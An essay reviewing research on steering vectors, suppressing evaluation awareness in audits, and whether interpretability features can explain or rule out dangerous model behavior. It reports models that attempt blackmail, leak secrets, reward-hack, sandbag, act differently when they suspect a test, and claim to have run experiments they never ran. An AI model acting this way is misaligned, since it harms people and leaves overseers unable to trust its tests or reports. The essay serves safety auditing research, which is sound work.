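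The side effects in the table are plausible. Hua mentions that one of the autoencoder features Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5 represented "AI safety". Suppressing it could make the model less likely to recognize a test, but also less concerned about safety. Calling a scenario real instead of fictional implies that someone might get hurt, as well as that the scenario isn't a test. A reply to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* raises a similar concern about the measurement. Steering might reduce mentions of tests partly by making the model less willing to say controversial things, or less aware of what influences its decisions.

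Fewer mentions of tests are therefore weak evidence for the first premise. Reading the representation with a separate probe after the edit would be better, as with any other feature. Auditors could also look for side effects by setting test awareness to its normal deployment value in runs that already resemble real use. An edit without side effects should change little in these runs, since the model has hardly any test awareness to remove. In the second case in the table, the side effect would show up as a rise in misbehavior from 0 to 8 percent even in these runs. It is hard to find realistic runs in which the model has a chance to misbehave and does not suspect a test.

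The edit is also ambiguous because "not a test" doesn't specify what the model takes the situation to be instead. It could be a casual conversation, a real emergency or a story. The "Testing vs. Conversation" and "fictional vs. real" vectors set different alternatives, so they may produce different behavior even if both completely remove the representation of a test. This could explain why the vectors for Sonnet 4.5 disagreed, even if neither had a side effect in the usual sense.

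### What control vectors rule out

The random controls for Opus 4.6 rule out the explanation that any edit of that size would make the model misbehave more. Like other random controls, they don't show which feature was responsible, so they can't distinguish between the two hypothetical cases in which misbehavior rises to 8 percent.

Vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs are a stricter control. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes a replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. They steered every layer at once and checked with math and tool-use tests that the model still worked. One control vector, made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, affected blackmail about as much as a vector made to suppress test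 awareness.

The effect also depended on the sign. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model often said it was in a test, and it didn't blackmail anyone. Smith concludes that such vectors aren't neutral baselines and that laboratories should rely on them less. But a control with a large effect is still useful, because it shows that a large effect alone isn't evidence that researchers have changed the right feature.

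The book vector may have worked partly by changing test awareness, since mentions of a test and blackmail moved in opposite directions. If so, its effect would support the idea that test awareness restrains the model, although the shelf sentences would still be a poor control. Other results don't fit this explanation. One vector reduced mentions of tests and also made misbehavior less likely in runs where the model mentioned no test, and some effects reversed as the steering became stronger. The researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real differences between behavior in tests and in use, but they want more evidence.

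Splitting a vector into its parts can be more informative than comparing it with unrelated vectors. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* made a vector from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said an automated grader would evaluate the answer, and the other said a human would. Steering towards the automated grader made a model more willing to cause a death or leak company secrets in simulated scenarios. But the prompts in each pair differed both in who would evaluate the answer and in whether the evaluator would look for correctness or quality.

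A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* separated the two. Each table cell gives the result at a steering strength of −0.1 and then at +0.1, where positive values steer towards the automated grader.

| Vector | Causing a death | Leaking secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.88 | 13, 23 |
| Who evaluates | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72, 0.72 | 12, 23 |
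| What they look for | 0.56, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.92 | 18, 15 |
| Random | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.62 | 18, 17 |

The increase in harmful actions apparently came from the feature for what the evaluator would look for, and the increase in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) from the feature for who the evaluator was. The original vector was fat-handed because it changed both features, and a random control alone would not have revealed this. The numbers are rough. The random vector changed leaking by 0.16, as much as the original did, but all the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests only about 50 runs per condition, so a difference of 0.16 could be due to chance.

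### Checking against a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose deployment behavior they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model write code without type hints during tests, as it would in deployment. So steering can recover deployment behavior in at least one case where that behavior is known.

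This is limited evidence about safety audits because the behavior tested, using type hints, is harmless. If the vector had also weakened the model's concern about harm, the test would probably have missed it, because using type hints has nothing to do with harm. In a test about blackmail, the same side effect could produce a false alarm.

Changing the prompt provides another comparison. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what auditors usually fear. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite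 directions.

If this holds more widely, auditors who suppress test awareness may be editing the wrong variable, and the model's belief about what the test measures may be what matters. The GLM-5 researchers reached a similar view from preliminary results, in which vectors representing a test's purpose seemed at least as effective as vectors representing whether there was a test.

Another prompt experiment seems at first to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that gave the model a chance to cheat. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1. The drop may reflect not only being told about the test but also being told what it measures. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls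 the work very tentative.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3's activations towards unawareness of being tested doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, but the effect differed between models. Auditors therefore can't assume that removing test awareness always makes behavior worse, or that a correction for one model will work for another.

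Auditors may sometimes be able to change the prompt instead of editing the feature. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that test awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared even in capable models when the researchers removed instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking. Changing the prompt may also have side effects, but auditors can at least read what they changed.

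### Explaining what a model did

After an incident, people want to know why the model acted as it did. Suppose a model attempts blackmail, and investigators blame an internal representation of desperation. Their argument is:

1. Desperation was high when the model attempted blackmail.
2. If desperation had been at a normal level and the model's other features had been the same, the model would not have attempted it.
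3. So the model attempted blackmail because of desperation.

A safety argument that relies on a feature needs the full causal claim to hold for a particular run. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *What Functional Emotion Actually Means* (2026), an essay about the research, describes these representations as 171 vectors, calls them "mechanisms", and reports that amplifying desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

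Amplifying the desperation vector shows that it can increase blackmail. To explain an attempt in an unedited run, investigators would also have to find that desperation was high in that run and that lowering it within its natural range stops the attempt. They would need to separate desperation from features that often accompany it, such as urgency or the presence of a threat. They would also need to specify what replaces desperation when it is lowered, since a model that represents calm might act differently from one that represents resignation.

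An emotion may also increase harmful behavior in one setting and reduce it in another. In Anthropic's tests of a Mythos model, amplifying vectors for negative emotions reduced destructive tool calls. A finding that desperation makes blackmail more likely therefore wouldn't show that negative emotions make models more dangerous in general.

Investigators increasingly use plain-language descriptions of activations. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, an auxiliary network that turns an activation vector into an English description. In one conversation, the model wrote a game-playing program and reported that the new version won decisively in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions for the tokens in that report included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

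This supports the claim that the model's activations held the information that no experiment had taken place. It does not show whether that information affected what the model wrote. Investigators could test this by editing the information in the activations and running the conversation again.

Anthropic's list of findings includes conversations in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so and behaved well. It also includes conversations in which the model represented the situation as a test of whether it would refuse, yet complied with the request. Since the same representation accompanied both good and bad behavior, its presence doesn't explain either.

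The scores in later assessments include a causal judgment, since a score of 6 out of 10 for test awareness means that the descriptions connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A judge model gave 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts a 6 or higher, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behavior. The objection is fair, because a judge can find a plausible connection by reading descriptions, but someone has to change the awareness to find out whether the choice would have been different.

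### Assuring that something dangerous is absent

The most ambitious use of features is to show that a model will not do something. For deception, the argument might be:

1. The monitored features include every internal state that could lead the model to deceive people.
2. None of these features was active in the tests, and the tests would have shown it if one had been.
3. The features will stay inactive in deployment.
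4. So the model won't deceive people in deployment.

The first premise is about the choice of variables as well as their effects. If researchers missed a feature, or if a more specific one absorbed it, their monitor can fail to detect deception. Dictionaries from different training runs differ in many of their features, so finding no deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none. Natarajan and colleagues' results add another reason for doubt, because if deception comes in several kinds with different signs in the activations, one inactive "deception feature" doesn't rule out the other kinds.

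Supporting the second premise requires transcripts that are representative of how the model is used. For the Mythos 5.1 analysis, Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and took the activations from an early version of the model. Choosing flagged transcripts is a sensible way to find problems and learn what they look like, but it can't show how rare a state is in the many unflagged transcripts.

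In a separate check, Anthropic examined 500 random transcripts from biology and chemistry tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) without using internal features, and found no sign of any that would have affected the results. Finding zero cases in 500 puts the true rate below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for sandbagging that the grader can recognize.

Because of these gaps, developers have good reason not to base an assurance on features alone. Anthropic also supports its claim about severe misalignment with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of its current models' training. Each kind of evidence can fail for its own reasons, and a missing feature would not undermine them all.

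### Whether useful control is enough

Some interpretability researchers think the field should focus less on finding a model's true mechanisms and more on solving practical problems. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reviews one such proposal, to judge methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for the real goal. On this view, a steering vector that reliably makes a model safer is valuable even if nobody can say which feature it changes.

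This is largely right for alarms and deployed edits. Safety arguments for both depend on results that developers can measure directly, and a causal explanation that doesn't improve those results adds little. Requiring one first could also delay useful safeguards, just as doctors would have gone without useful drugs if they had prescribed only those whose mechanisms they understood.

The review's own example is harder to defend in this way. Steering Sonnet 4.5 raised misbehavior from 0 to 8 percent, and the review calls the second figure more realistic. But an audit is useful if its estimate is closer to how the model behaves in real use, not just because it finds more misbehavior. A vector that also weakened the model's concern about harm could have produced the same 8 percent.

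A pragmatist can answer that this, too, is measurable. Developers could predict a rate of misbehavior from edited tests, deploy the model, and check the prediction. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is a step toward such a check. If edited tests predicted behavior accurately across many models, auditors would have good reason to trust the tests without knowing exactly what the edit changes.

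That record would cover only behavior common enough to observe and mild enough to risk. An audit for catastrophic behavior has to be right before anyone sees the behavior in use, and the next model may recognize tests differently from the models in the record. An auditor who relies on the record in such a case assumes that the edit still works by the same path and still has only small side effects. To defend that assumption, they need evidence about what the edit changes inside the model.
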